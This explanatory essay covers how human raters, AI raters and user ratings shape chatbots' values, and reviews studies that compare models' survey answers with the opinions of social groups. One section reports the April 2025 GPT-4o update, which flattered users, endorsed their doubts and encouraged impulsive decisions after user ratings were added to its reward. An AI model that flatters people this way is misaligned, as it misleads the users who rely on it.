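AI models have also replaced many raters. Anthropic published an early example, Constitutional AI (2022), in which a model compared answers using written principles. Developers outside the large companies were drawn to AI raters partly because good human comparisons were expensive and hard to share.

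In Interconnects' *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*, a former researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, describes how the team bought ratings from commercial vendors to release for others to study. The team could not fully check how the vendors treated their workers, so as a precaution it requested only raters in the United States, at a higher price. This greatly changed whose judgments the data contained, although the decision had nothing to do with values. Legal disputes then delayed or prevented the release of several datasets. The author compares the vendors to a sandwich shop that sells a customer a sandwich and then decides whether the customer may eat it.

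UltraFeedback (2023) avoided these problems by using OpenAI's GPT-4 as the rater. GPT-4 scored four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions. Hugging Face trained a chatbot called Zephyr on these scores with direct preference optimization, without hiring anyone to compare answers. The Allen Institute for AI used a similar procedure for Tülu 3, with the later GPT-4o as judge.

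Such a chatbot has no rater pool of its own, but people's preferences still reach it indirectly. OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on human comparisons made under OpenAI's guidelines, and GPT-4 then judged the answers used to train Zephyr. UltraFeedback's creators wrote the four criteria, but when two answers satisfied them about equally, the judgment had to depend on GPT-4's own leanings, much as it depends on a human rater's habits when guidelines don't settle the choice. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Zheng and colleagues found that AI judges tend to favour longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing.

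An open model can therefore inherit some of another company's choices even though its developer never saw that company's guidelines or knew who its raters were. How much it inherits depends on the subject. GPT-4's ratings of whether an answer followed an instruction are probably close to anyone else's, but its ratings of how well an answer discusses abortion may not be. Anyone can download and inspect UltraFeedback's scores, which isn't true of most human ratings. But OpenAI has not described in any detail the training that led GPT-4 to prefer one answer to another.

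### Ratings from users

ChatGPT's users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They are better judges than contractors in that they know what they meant by the question and there are hundreds of millions of them. But they have no guidelines, and the ratings come only from users who choose to give them.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users then had. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

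OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer account. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec, its public description of how models should behave. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive eagerness to please. It called this an early assessment and thought the other changes, including one to how the model used its memory of past conversations, might also have contributed to the sycophancy.

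Users' preferences also influenced the decision to release the model. In a trial with a small share of users, people liked the new version, and its scores on OpenAI's standard tests looked good. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users and later called this "the wrong call". It promised that such doubts could block future releases even when test and trial results looked good.

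The episode is evidence against the idea that a larger and more varied pool would by itself give a chatbot better values. These ratings came from far more people than any vendor could supply, yet they appear to have pushed the model toward telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI responded by giving more weight to a few in-house testers who, in its words, had "internalized the Model Spec". Those testers were right about GPT-4o, but their authority came from knowing the company's standard.

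OpenAI also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would still let users decide, but would ask for a more considered judgment. A person who enjoys being told that a reckless plan is brilliant may feel differently after trying it. Long-term satisfaction is much harder to measure than clicks, because somebody has to choose when to ask and what counts as satisfaction.

### Larger pools and thinner records

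A larger pool reduces the influence of any one rater's quirks. If the public is evenly divided on a question, the share of a random sample on one side will typically differ from 50% by about 8 percentage points with 40 people, and by a quarter of a point with 40,000. But vendors do not sample at random. If they recruit from a population in which 70% take one side, the share among 40,000 raters will be very close to 70%, not 50%.

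Since 2022, recruiting has shifted mainly toward skill. InstructGPT's contractors were already well educated, and vendors now look for doctorates and years of professional experience. Specialization also shrinks the pool for each subject, since a vendor with 300,000 contractors may send a question about heart surgery to only a handful of them. The newer pools could still be more representative in some ways. InstructGPT's contractors seem to have been mostly young, and $85 an hour probably attracts older professionals who would never have worked for Mechanical Turk pay. Nobody outside the industry can tell from the public evidence whether the newer pools are more representative overall.

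Developers now publish less about their raters, so outsiders cannot check who they are. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported how many raters they had hired, how they chose them and where many came from. A year later, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld details of how the company had built its dataset and trained the model, citing competition and safety. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it disclosed that workers on data platforms had helped through "preference selection", and that it required those platforms to treat them fairly. It did not say how many workers there were or where they lived.

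Secrecy about raters is part of a wider trend. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades companies out of 100 on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the criteria also changed. According to Interconnects, Meta's lawyers refused to let the Llama 2 team say what data it had trained on.

Developers have become more open about the behaviour they want. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, which is far longer than the excerpts from its 2022 guidelines. Readers who accept the guidelines claim may think this a good trade, but a published specification is not the instructions a vendor gives its raters, and it does not show how much weight each reward signal has. OpenAI said its "primary reward signal" had restrained GPT-4o's flattery, yet it did not explain what the signal was or whose judgments, if anyone's, it contained.

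## Surveys that compare models' opinions with those of social groups

Because developers publish little about their raters, some researchers ask the finished model opinion-poll questions and look for the social groups whose answers are closest to the model's. If the small-pool claim is right, the model's answers should resemble those of the kind of people who rated it. If the guidelines claim is right, any resemblance would be a coincidence, or a sign that the developer's instructions express views the raters already shared.

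### Scoring a model with an opinion poll

The best-known test of this kind is OpinionQA, from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues' *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 US polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021, on subjects from guns and race to marriage and food. Pew recruits respondents by writing to randomly chosen addresses, and thousands of people answered each poll. It also records respondents' characteristics, so the researchers could calculate how each of 60 groups answered, such as Democrats, Mormons, widowed people or people with a family income below $30,000.

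A poll needs many respondents to measure the distribution of opinion, but a model can provide a distribution from a single question because it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The researchers showed each model a question with lettered options, read off the probability of each letter, and scaled the probabilities to add up to 100%. They then compared these with the percentages of people who chose each option, treating a 40% probability of "A" as equivalent to 40% of a population choosing A. They left the option of refusing to answer out of this calculation and compared refusals separately.

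The options usually run in order, from "a great deal" to "not at all", for example, so a near miss should count for less than an answer at the opposite end. The researchers therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which measures the least work needed to turn one spread of answers into the other. Work here means the share of answers moved, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. With N options, the distance can't exceed N − 1. The representativeness score is the average, over all questions, of

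1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1)

The score ranges from 0, when the two spreads are at opposite ends on every question, to 1, when they are identical on every question.

Suppose that 40% of people choose A, 30% B, 20% C and 10% D, while a model gives these options 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Turning the first distribution into the second means moving 30 percentage points three steps, from A to D, and 10 points one step, from B to C. The work is 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.0. Dividing by the maximum of 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of about 0.67.

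In this example the model reverses people's opinions and still scores 0.67, so a model can get a seemingly high score despite a lot of disagreement. A model certain of A, the most popular answer, would also score 0.67, while one that gave every option 25% would score 0.83. To score well, a model has to match the group's range of views, not just pick the group's most popular answer.

### The 2023 results

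Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Four were base models, and the researchers describe the other five as tuned with human feedback. However, two of those five, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, had only learned to imitate answers that people wrote. The newest OpenAI model tested, text-davinci-003, had also gone through reinforcement learning.

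None of the nine models matched the American public's opinions well. All 60 groups were closer to the population as a whole than any model was. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change.

The base models resembled one another. Their answers were closest to those of people with low incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics, and several matched conservatives better than liberals. The answers of OpenAI's tuned models were closest to those of people who were liberal, well educated, well off and not religious.

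| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |
| Did not finish high school | 0.801 | 0.684 | −0.117 |
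| Postgraduate education | 0.775 | 0.716 | −0.059 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 | −0.095 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.698 | −0.072 |

The gaps between groups are small. Text-davinci-003's answers are closer to those of liberals than to those of very conservative people by 0.06, which on a four-option question is less than a fifth of the distance from one answer to the next. The gap between the richest and poorest groups is under 0.02.

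The differences between the two models are mostly larger. The tuned model fits every group worse than davinci does, and it is closest to liberals only because the fit dropped least for them.

The main reason is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. For example, it assigned more than 99% to approving of Joe Biden, although liberals disagree about him. When Santurkar and colleagues replaced each group's spread of answers with its most common answer, they found that the model's answers had converged on the typical views of liberals and moderates. They describe the result as close to a caricature of those groups. RLHF's tendency to amplify small majorities among raters could explain why the model put so much probability on one answer.

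Tuning may not explain the whole difference between the two models, because OpenAI built text-davinci-003 from a different base model, code-davinci-002, which the researchers did not test. Tuning also did not have this effect on AI21's model. The tuned version scored 0.778 with very conservative people and 0.782 with very liberal ones, and its overall pattern was much like that of the base models.

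Even OpenAI's tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were closer to conservatives than to liberals on religion. The researchers also told models to answer as members of particular groups, such as Republicans or Hindus. This usually improved the match a little, but the models still matched some groups better than others.

### Whether the models resembled their raters

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models "line up with" the InstructGPT contractors, who were mostly young people with degrees. None of the contractors surveyed was 65 or older, and the researchers listed people over 65 among the groups that all the models represented poorly. But they did not conclude that their method could reveal who a model's raters were, because the raters and data behind OpenAI's commercial models were not public.

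Their caution was justified because OpenAI had published nothing about its contractors' politics, religion or income, so the resemblance rests mainly on education and age. The education result fits the contractors, but it would also fit the researchers who chose them and wrote the guidelines, so it doesn't distinguish the small-pool claim from the guidelines claim.

The age result does not fit the small-pool claim well. The base model davinci, which no rater had influenced, matched people over 65 less closely than people under 30, with a gap of 0.025. In text-davinci-003, the gap was 0.002. If a lack of older raters had caused the poor match, tuning should have widened the gap.

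### Parties and countries

Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), in *The political ideology of conversational AI*, compared ChatGPT with political parties soon after its release in November 2022. They used voting advice websites, which ask people whether they agree with a list of statements and then show which party is closest. On the 38 statements of Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, ChatGPT's answers were a 72.4% match with the Greens' positions, 55.3% with the conservatives' and 38.2% with the nationalists'. ChatGPT agreed, for instance, that air travel should be taxed more.

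In the Netherlands, the closest party was GroenLinks, also a left-wing green party, though the match was only 47%. In the 2021 elections, the German Greens had won 14.8% of the vote and GroenLinks 5.2%. The Greens remained the closest match in Germany, sometimes tied with the Socialists, when the researchers reworded the German statements, reversed their order or translated them.

Hartmann and colleagues also gave ChatGPT the Political Compass, a popular online quiz, which rated it left-wing and libertarian. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) checked that quiz against questions from the World Values Survey, an academic survey of many countries. They collected 88,110 answers from 11 models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and most prompts allowed free-text replies. Tuned models generally leaned further left than base models, though how much depended on the wording.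 The quiz had exaggerated GPT-3.5's lean.

*Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) compared ChatGPT's answers to 16 questions on political economy with those of people in the European Social Survey. ChatGPT's answers were further to the left than where it placed itself on a left–right scale, particularly on the environment, civil rights and inequality.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) is the main early study that compares a model's opinions with those of different countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. The researchers averaged people's answers within each country and compared them with the answers of one Anthropic model. Their measure, based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, also runs from 0 to 1 but doesn't account for the order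 of the options.

The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, its answers were not similar to those of any country surveyed. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it in the surveys.

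When Durmus and colleagues asked the model questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, its answers were not closest to those of people who speak these languages. Asking it how someone from a given country would respond did bring its answers closest to that country's, on average, but could also produce a stereotype. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, roughly the same share as in the United States. When asked to answer as a Russian, the model gave that option a probability of 74%.

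The people who supplied the human feedback for this model were mainly North Americans, and Durmus and colleagues say the group's demographics roughly matched the US census. The feedback itself may have been less representative, since about 20 workers had produced most of the comparisons for Anthropic's 2022 assistant.

The small-pool claim implies that American raters would produce an American lean. But when Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of RLHF, they were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. If the raters had been the main source of the lean, more training on their choices should have strengthened it. The base model's training text was mostly in English, which may have mattered more.

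The lean remained even though Anthropic had also trained this model on a short list of principles, including some about considering perspectives from outside the United States. The researchers did not test the model without those principles, so the principles may have reduced the lean.

### Reward models

A chatbot reflects every stage of its training, but if a rater pool's views survive anywhere, they should be in the reward model. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) applied the OpinionQA method to seven publicly downloadable reward models. Reward models score answers rather than write them, so Elle had them score every possible answer to each question, then converted the scores into percentages to compare with the polls.

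How well a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on which model it was. A second dataset, PRISM, records the backgrounds and opinions of people who talked with chatbots. In that dataset, the models' match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93.

The ranking of the groups was much more stable. Elle measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the groups come in the same order for two models and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. On OpinionQA, the correlation averaged 0.67 over all pairs of models. The rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), less similar for levels of education (0.42), and almost unrelated for citizens and non-citizens (0.05).

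The reward models best matched the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. These rankings are surprising after the 2023 results because they look much more like those of the base models Santurkar and colleagues tested than those of text-davinci-003. In their tables, the base model davinci scored highest with Southerners among the regions, the poorest group among the income groups, and people who had not finished high school among the education levels.

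Perhaps these reward models inherited much of their profile from the language models they were built from. Their scores may also have produced fairly even percentages, which would match any group whose opinions are evenly spread. Either way, training on comparisons does not always give a reward model the liberal, educated profile of OpenAI's chatbots.

The similar rankings are a problem for the small-pool claim, because the seven models were not all trained on judgments from the same raters. UltraRM, for example, comes from the UltraFeedback project, which used GPT-4 as its rater. If each pool's own opinions determined the order of the groups, the orders should have differed more. But seven open models, all run by Elle in 2024, are weak evidence about large companies' private reward models.

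### Models from 2025 and 2026

The models in the 2023 studies are long out of date. The broadest newer measurement is Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues' *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), which they have since extended to 43 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They told each model to act as an American voter and to support or oppose policies in 46 questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey. They then placed the models and 60,000 real voters on a single scale, chosen to best capture the differences between people's answers. The average strong Democrat scored about −3 and the average strong Republican about +4.2.

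Every model was on the Democratic side. The most liberal ones, including GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM 5 Turbo, were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. The most conservative, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. xAI's Grok models were the most conservative family on average.

The political part of the 2023 pattern therefore still holds. The scale measures only partisanship, so it can't show whether current models are still closest to rich and well-educated people.

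Most models were to the left of strong Democrats on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare, but between the two parties on guns, immigration and taxes. Mistral Large was liberal on abortion and strongly conservative on policing. Across all issues, about half of the models' positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

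Models were also more consistent than most people. The median voter took the same political side in about 73% of answers, while a typical model did so in about 82%, roughly the level of a strong partisan. Both figures are estimates based on how much each respondent's answers varied.

Aldahoul and colleagues got different results when they asked the models to vote on 1,221 measures from Congress. Most models fell between the parties on the main partisan dimension, perhaps because the text of a bill often doesn't make clear which side it favours. GLM 5 Turbo, one of the most liberal models in the voter survey, was one of the most conservative in this test.

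The contrast between base and tuned models has also lasted. The base versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 were mostly near the political centre, while the tuned versions were close to the average strong Democrat. Qwen shifted the most, by 3.4 points. The tuned versions had been through both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, so either could have caused the shift.

To find out whether the lean appears outside surveys, Aldahoul and colleagues took 1,019 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave these to five newer models, and three AI judges classified the answers. Most answers were neutral, from 64% for Mistral Large 3 to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rest leaned liberal more often than conservative, by 23.5 percentage points for Mistral, 14.8 for Claude and 7.1 for Grok 4.1 Fast, compared with 6.3 for the original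 ChatGPT answers. Grok's gap was small because it gave more conservative answers than any other model, which offset many of its liberal ones. It leaned right on war and surveillance and left on criminal justice. The judges were unanimous on only about 52–64% of the answers, so small differences between models may mean little.

How far left a model appears also depends on the country. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots on parties and issues in Sweden's 2026 election. GPT usually wrote balanced or ambivalent text, while Grok and DeepSeek more often wrote text that only supported the position in question. The content of Claude's, DeepSeek's, Gemini's and Mistral's text was similar, while Grok's differed on several questions about migration, crime and gender. In a similar American set-up, Röttger and colleagues (2026) found that all the models they tested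 leaned toward the Democrats. The Swedish study suggests that political context partly explains why this result differs from its own findings, since Swedish politics is generally further to the left.

The models that leaned toward the Democrats come from American, Chinese and French companies, among others. These companies presumably don't share a rater pool or guidelines, so their models' shared lean is unlikely to come from the quirks of a few dozen contractors at any one company. It could still come from vendors in many countries recruiting the same type of person, or from web text and AI-written answers that many developers use.

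Even models from the same developer can differ considerably. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3's answers about abortion, collected in February 2026, with Grok 4.3's answers, collected in July. When the test conversation presented the user as strongly liberal, the average stance by the third turn was 9.18 on the study's scale for Grok 3 and 3.93 for Grok 4.3, although these averages are based on only 28 and 15 answers. The share of third turns in which Grok addressed the question also fell, from 56% to 30%.

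## What the opinion surveys can and cannot show

An opinion survey can reveal something about a model's raters only if three assumptions hold. The model must give much the same answer however the question is presented. Its survey answers must match what it tells users. And if its answers resemble those of a social group, this must be because it learned that group's preferences in training. Researchers have tested the first two assumptions directly, with mixed results, but a survey alone cannot test the third.

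### Whether the answers are stable

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. As in OpinionQA, the method was to measure the probability that a model gave each lettered option. The questions concern facts such as a person's sex, health insurance and income, and about 3.2 million Americans had answered them. Americans divide almost evenly on sex, while most say that they have not given birth in the past year. The base models spread their probability about as evenly on one question as on the other, so the content of the question seems to have had little effect on their answers.

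The option letters had a large effect on the models' answers. The researchers rearranged the options many times while keeping the labels A, B, C and so on in place, so a model that responded only to content would choose A no more often than any other letter. All the models had a substantial bias toward A, about as strong in tuned models as in base models. Swapping the two options in the question about sex could change GPT-2's answers from too many men to too many women.

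Averaging a model's answers over the different orders cancels out this bias. Once averaged, the base models gave every option nearly the same probability. Tuned models varied more between questions, but were also closer to an even split than to the population of the United States or of any one state. GPT-4 was the model most similar to the census, but it was closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

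A model that divides its answers evenly can score as similar to a group without sharing its opinion. Suppose one group splits 55–45 on a yes-or-no question and another splits 80–20. A model that answers 50–50 gets a representativeness score of 0.95 with the first group and 0.70 with the second. It would get the same scores if both groups' splits were reversed.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the OpinionQA data as well. The groups that gave the most even answers were the poorest among income groups, moderates among political groups, and Protestants and Catholics among religious groups. Santurkar and colleagues had found these groups closest to the base models. People over 65 and widowed people, whom all the models matched poorly, gave the least even answers in their categories. A lack of older raters is therefore not needed to explain the poor match with older people.

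Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues are less convincing when they suggest that the shift toward liberal, educated and wealthy people in OpenAI's tuned models could also be an artifact. Text-davinci-003 assigned nearly all the probability to single answers, which is the opposite of an even split. Santurkar and colleagues also report that their results held when they changed the order of the options and the prompt format. In the newer study, three of the largest tuned models did not follow the evenness pattern before the correction for option order.

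In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested whether models answer opinion questions less consistently than factual ones. They compared three sets of factual questions with three sets about opinions and values, using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They changed the wording, spelling, layout, labels or option order of each prompt and calculated how often a model gave its most common answer. A model that chose "agree" in eight of ten versions would score 0.8.

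| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Near synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Different labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Different layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Different option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Average over all changes | 0.849 | 0.787 |

Opinion answers were less stable than factual ones under every kind of change, though the overall gap is modest. The option-order figures are questionable. Some of the factual questions are school science questions that such models usually get right, and a model that still picks the right answer after it moves should score well above 0.485. If the calculation compared the letters chosen rather than the options they stood for, a perfectly consistent model would look inconsistent.

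*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) gives a more moderate estimate for recent models. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 predict how people of a given background would answer survey questions. Reversing the options changed 9.8% of Sonnet's predictions and 10.8% of Haiku's on the General Social Survey, an American survey, and 14.3% and 22.6% on the World Values Survey. Rerunning the test changed only 1.1% and 2.6%. These were predictions about other people, so a model's own stated opinions might be more or less stable. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested models on the Political Compass quiz and found that language, phrasing and option order significantly affected the positions of all seven of its models with more than a billion parameters.

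Technical settings can matter even more than wording. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave four small tuned models 143 questions from the World Values Survey. The models gave either a number alone or an explanation followed by a number. They generated these answers either by always choosing the most probable next word or by drawing words at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do.

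Libovický measured the gap between a model's average answers and a country's, with 0 as a perfect match. When a Mistral model explained its answers, its gap from Americans depended on how it chose words. The gap was 0.022 when it drew words at random, similar to the gap between two Western countries. It was 0.188 when the model always took the most probable word, nearly three times the gap between Germany and Iran (0.069). Depending on the setting, a researcher who tried only one could report that the model answers like a Westerner or like nobody in the survey.

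### Whether survey answers predict what users see

People seldom ask a chatbot to choose from a lettered list of opinions. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tests how much this matters using the Political Compass, a quiz of 62 statements, each with four possible answers and no neutral option. Ten of 12 earlier studies that gave the quiz to language models used prompts intended to force a choice.

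Without such a prompt, most of the ten models seldom chose an option. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never did, and even the model that chose most often failed to do so for about a quarter of the statements. Of the 100 unusable answers that the researchers read, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, 63 included arguments for both sides, and only 6 were outright refusals. OpinionQA did not detect this behaviour because it measured the probability of each answer letter, regardless of what the model would have written. By that measure, Santurkar and colleagues found refusal rates as low as 1–2%, although developers had encouraged their tuned models not to take sides on contentious issues.

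Attempts to force the models to answer had uneven results. One prompt told the model that the user would lose their job if it did not comply, and another added that the user's grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 complied for at least 80% of the statements, while GPT-4 hardly ever did. Llama 2 followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt included a threat.

The exact wording of the question also affected the answers. Röttger and colleagues tried ten near-identical openings on the two models that complied most. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and a Mistral model did so on 14. Both models' positions on the quiz's chart shifted by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

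The researchers then asked the same two models for free text, such as a blog post giving their opinion. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. No statement showed the reverse pattern. The models may have tended to agree when they had to choose an option, which the quiz would have counted as political opinion. Most of the economic changes were toward the right, and most of the social ones were toward the libertarian end. Even the free-text prompts required a clear stance, so they still differed from ordinary use.

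Faulborn and colleagues tested 11 models with both the Political Compass and the World Values Survey. They wrote a politically opposite version of each statement so that they wouldn't mistake a habit of agreeing for a political lean, and they counted a model that agreed with both versions as having no lean. They also varied the opening of the prompt in ten ways, nine of which allowed free-text answers. Asking for a rating from 1 to 5 instead shifted the results by large and unpredictable amounts.

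The choice of statements also made a difference. GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass statement that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support. It also agreed with a World Values Survey statement that the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. The first answer counts as right-wing and the second as left-wing, though plenty of people hold both views.

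Base models were especially hard to place politically. The base version of Llama 2 7B leaned moderately left when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right when the prompt asked it to "please respond". Most tuned models varied less between prompts. Any comparison between a base model and its tuned version therefore relies on an unreliable measurement of the base model, and using a single prompt can make the shift from training look larger or smaller than it is.

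Even free-text tests can create part of the lean they measure. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) compared two ways of writing test prompts on six topics, including immigration, climate change and the war in Ukraine. One set inserted a fixed phrase about the topic into templates taken from real conversations. For the other, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote whole prompts modelled on messages from real users. People who ranked the prompts found Claude's about as realistic as genuine ones and the templated ones less realistic. Three AI judges scored each answer from −2, entirely on one side of the issue, to +2, entirely on the other.

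On prompts meant as neutral requests for information about climate change, GPT 5.4 mini's average score was −1.63 with templates and −0.39 with realistic prompts. Both scores favor urgent action, but the first is close to advocacy and the second is a slight lean. The template used the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which the model seems to have responded to as if it asserted that the problem is serious. Across all 18 combinations of topic and task with neutral prompts, the two methods differed by 0.42 points on average. The template answers were 0.48 points from neutral and the realistic ones only 0.07.

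The scores also depended on the task. When GPT 5.4 mini was given a realistic prompt requesting help with a text in favour of urgent climate action, the score was −1.98, and when the prompt took the opposite side, it was +1.00. The model was largely doing what the user wanted. When users instead asked for its opinion in a way that suggested their own view, the scores were −1.04 and −0.14. Tests based on one-sided writing requests therefore measure how closely the model follows the request more than they measure its own lean.

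These results fit those of Aldahoul and colleagues, who found that newer models gave neutral answers to most real political questions from ChatGPT users. Their survey predicted which way the remaining answers more often leaned, but it would have been a poor guide to how often users saw any political lean.

### Averages that match and opinions that do not fit together

The representativeness score compares answers one question at a time and then takes an average, so it doesn't measure how opinions on different questions are related. Suppose half of a population supports stricter gun laws and half supports higher taxes. These could be the same people, or everyone who wants stricter gun laws could oppose higher taxes. A model that answers 50–50 to both questions would get a perfect score in either case, even though the two societies are politically very different.

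Combinations of opinions matter to the dispute about raters because a group's outlook depends partly on which views its members tend to hold together. A model that had absorbed the outlook of young graduates should reproduce their combinations of views as well as their average answer to each question.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, checked both, using 193 World Values Survey questions and ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They compared two ways of making a small model answer like a member of a group. One was an instruction in the prompt, and the other was OpinionGPT, versions of the model that other researchers had fine-tuned on Reddit posts by each group's members.

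OpinionGPT came closer than the simple instruction to people's answers on individual questions for eight of the ten groups. The researchers also measured how well each method reproduced the correlations between the groups' average answers to each pair of questions, with 1 being a perfect match. Two random halves of the human respondents matched each other at 0.999, while OpinionGPT scored 0.09 and the simple instruction 0.158. Both methods did badly on this measure, and OpinionGPT did worse despite its closer match on individual questions. The test used one small model and compared groups rather than individuals, so it is weak evidence of how large chatbots would do.

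Libovický studied the same problem by treating each conversation as one respondent who answered the whole questionnaire. The Mistral setting that matched Americans best on average had one of the worse matches in how answers to different questions correlated. Its distance from Americans on this measure was 1.62, while the distances between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Its answers were also too strongly correlated, as if every respondent followed the same few principles. Llama 3 matched Americans less well on average, but its correlations were closer to theirs, at a distance of 1.29.

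Santurkar and colleagues had found a related problem within OpinionQA. They identified the group that each model matched best overall, then checked whether that group was also the best match on each of 23 topics. For text-davinci-003, this was true only 57.5% of the time, averaged over traits such as income, religion and ideology. People are inconsistent too, but an average score cannot show that a model shares the whole outlook of a group such as educated liberals.

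### Why resemblance does not show origin

Even a stable and realistic match would not show how the model came to resemble the group. The InstructGPT contractors are the obvious test case because the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models seemed to fit them. But OpinionQA's 60 groups are all American, while only three of the 19 contractors who answered OpenAI's survey were American and more than half described themselves as Southeast Asian. Young graduates in Manila and Boston may have very different opinions about abortion, guns or religion.

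The results on religion show how little the comparison can establish. Four of the 19 respondents came from Bangladesh, a mostly Muslim country, yet American Muslims were not among the groups that OpenAI's tuned models matched best. This mismatch is weak evidence that the raters had little influence, because American Muslims are a poor substitute for Bangladeshi ones and the survey of raters did not cover religion. It is no better as evidence than the match on education.

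A fair test would need the contractors' own answers to the poll questions, which nobody has published. Even a close match with those answers would be ambiguous, because OpenAI had selected contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers. Also, one of the 60 groups must rank closest to any model, even one whose outputs no one has rated.

The guidelines could make a model resemble people who had no part in its training. According to the instructions that Ouyang and colleagues printed, OpenAI told raters in its final evaluation that a harmless answer does not denigrate "members of certain groups" or use biased language against them. If the training guidelines had a similar rule, a conservative contractor who applied it faithfully would mark down some harsh answers about immigrants. The resulting model might then give more liberal answers to poll questions about immigration, even though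 a conservative had rated it.

RLHF could encode the preferences of a small pool of raters even if the model's political opinions match theirs poorly. Few of InstructGPT's training prompts touched on morals or politics, and an opinion survey would not detect a shared preference for long or cautious answers.

### Which claims survive

Defenders of the surveys can reply that researchers should deal with instability by asking each question many times rather than abandoning the surveys. People's answers also depend on wording, although Röttger and colleagues consider the models much less stable than people. Kamal and colleagues do not think their results make surveys useless, but they think an answer should count as a belief only if it stays the same when the prompt changes.

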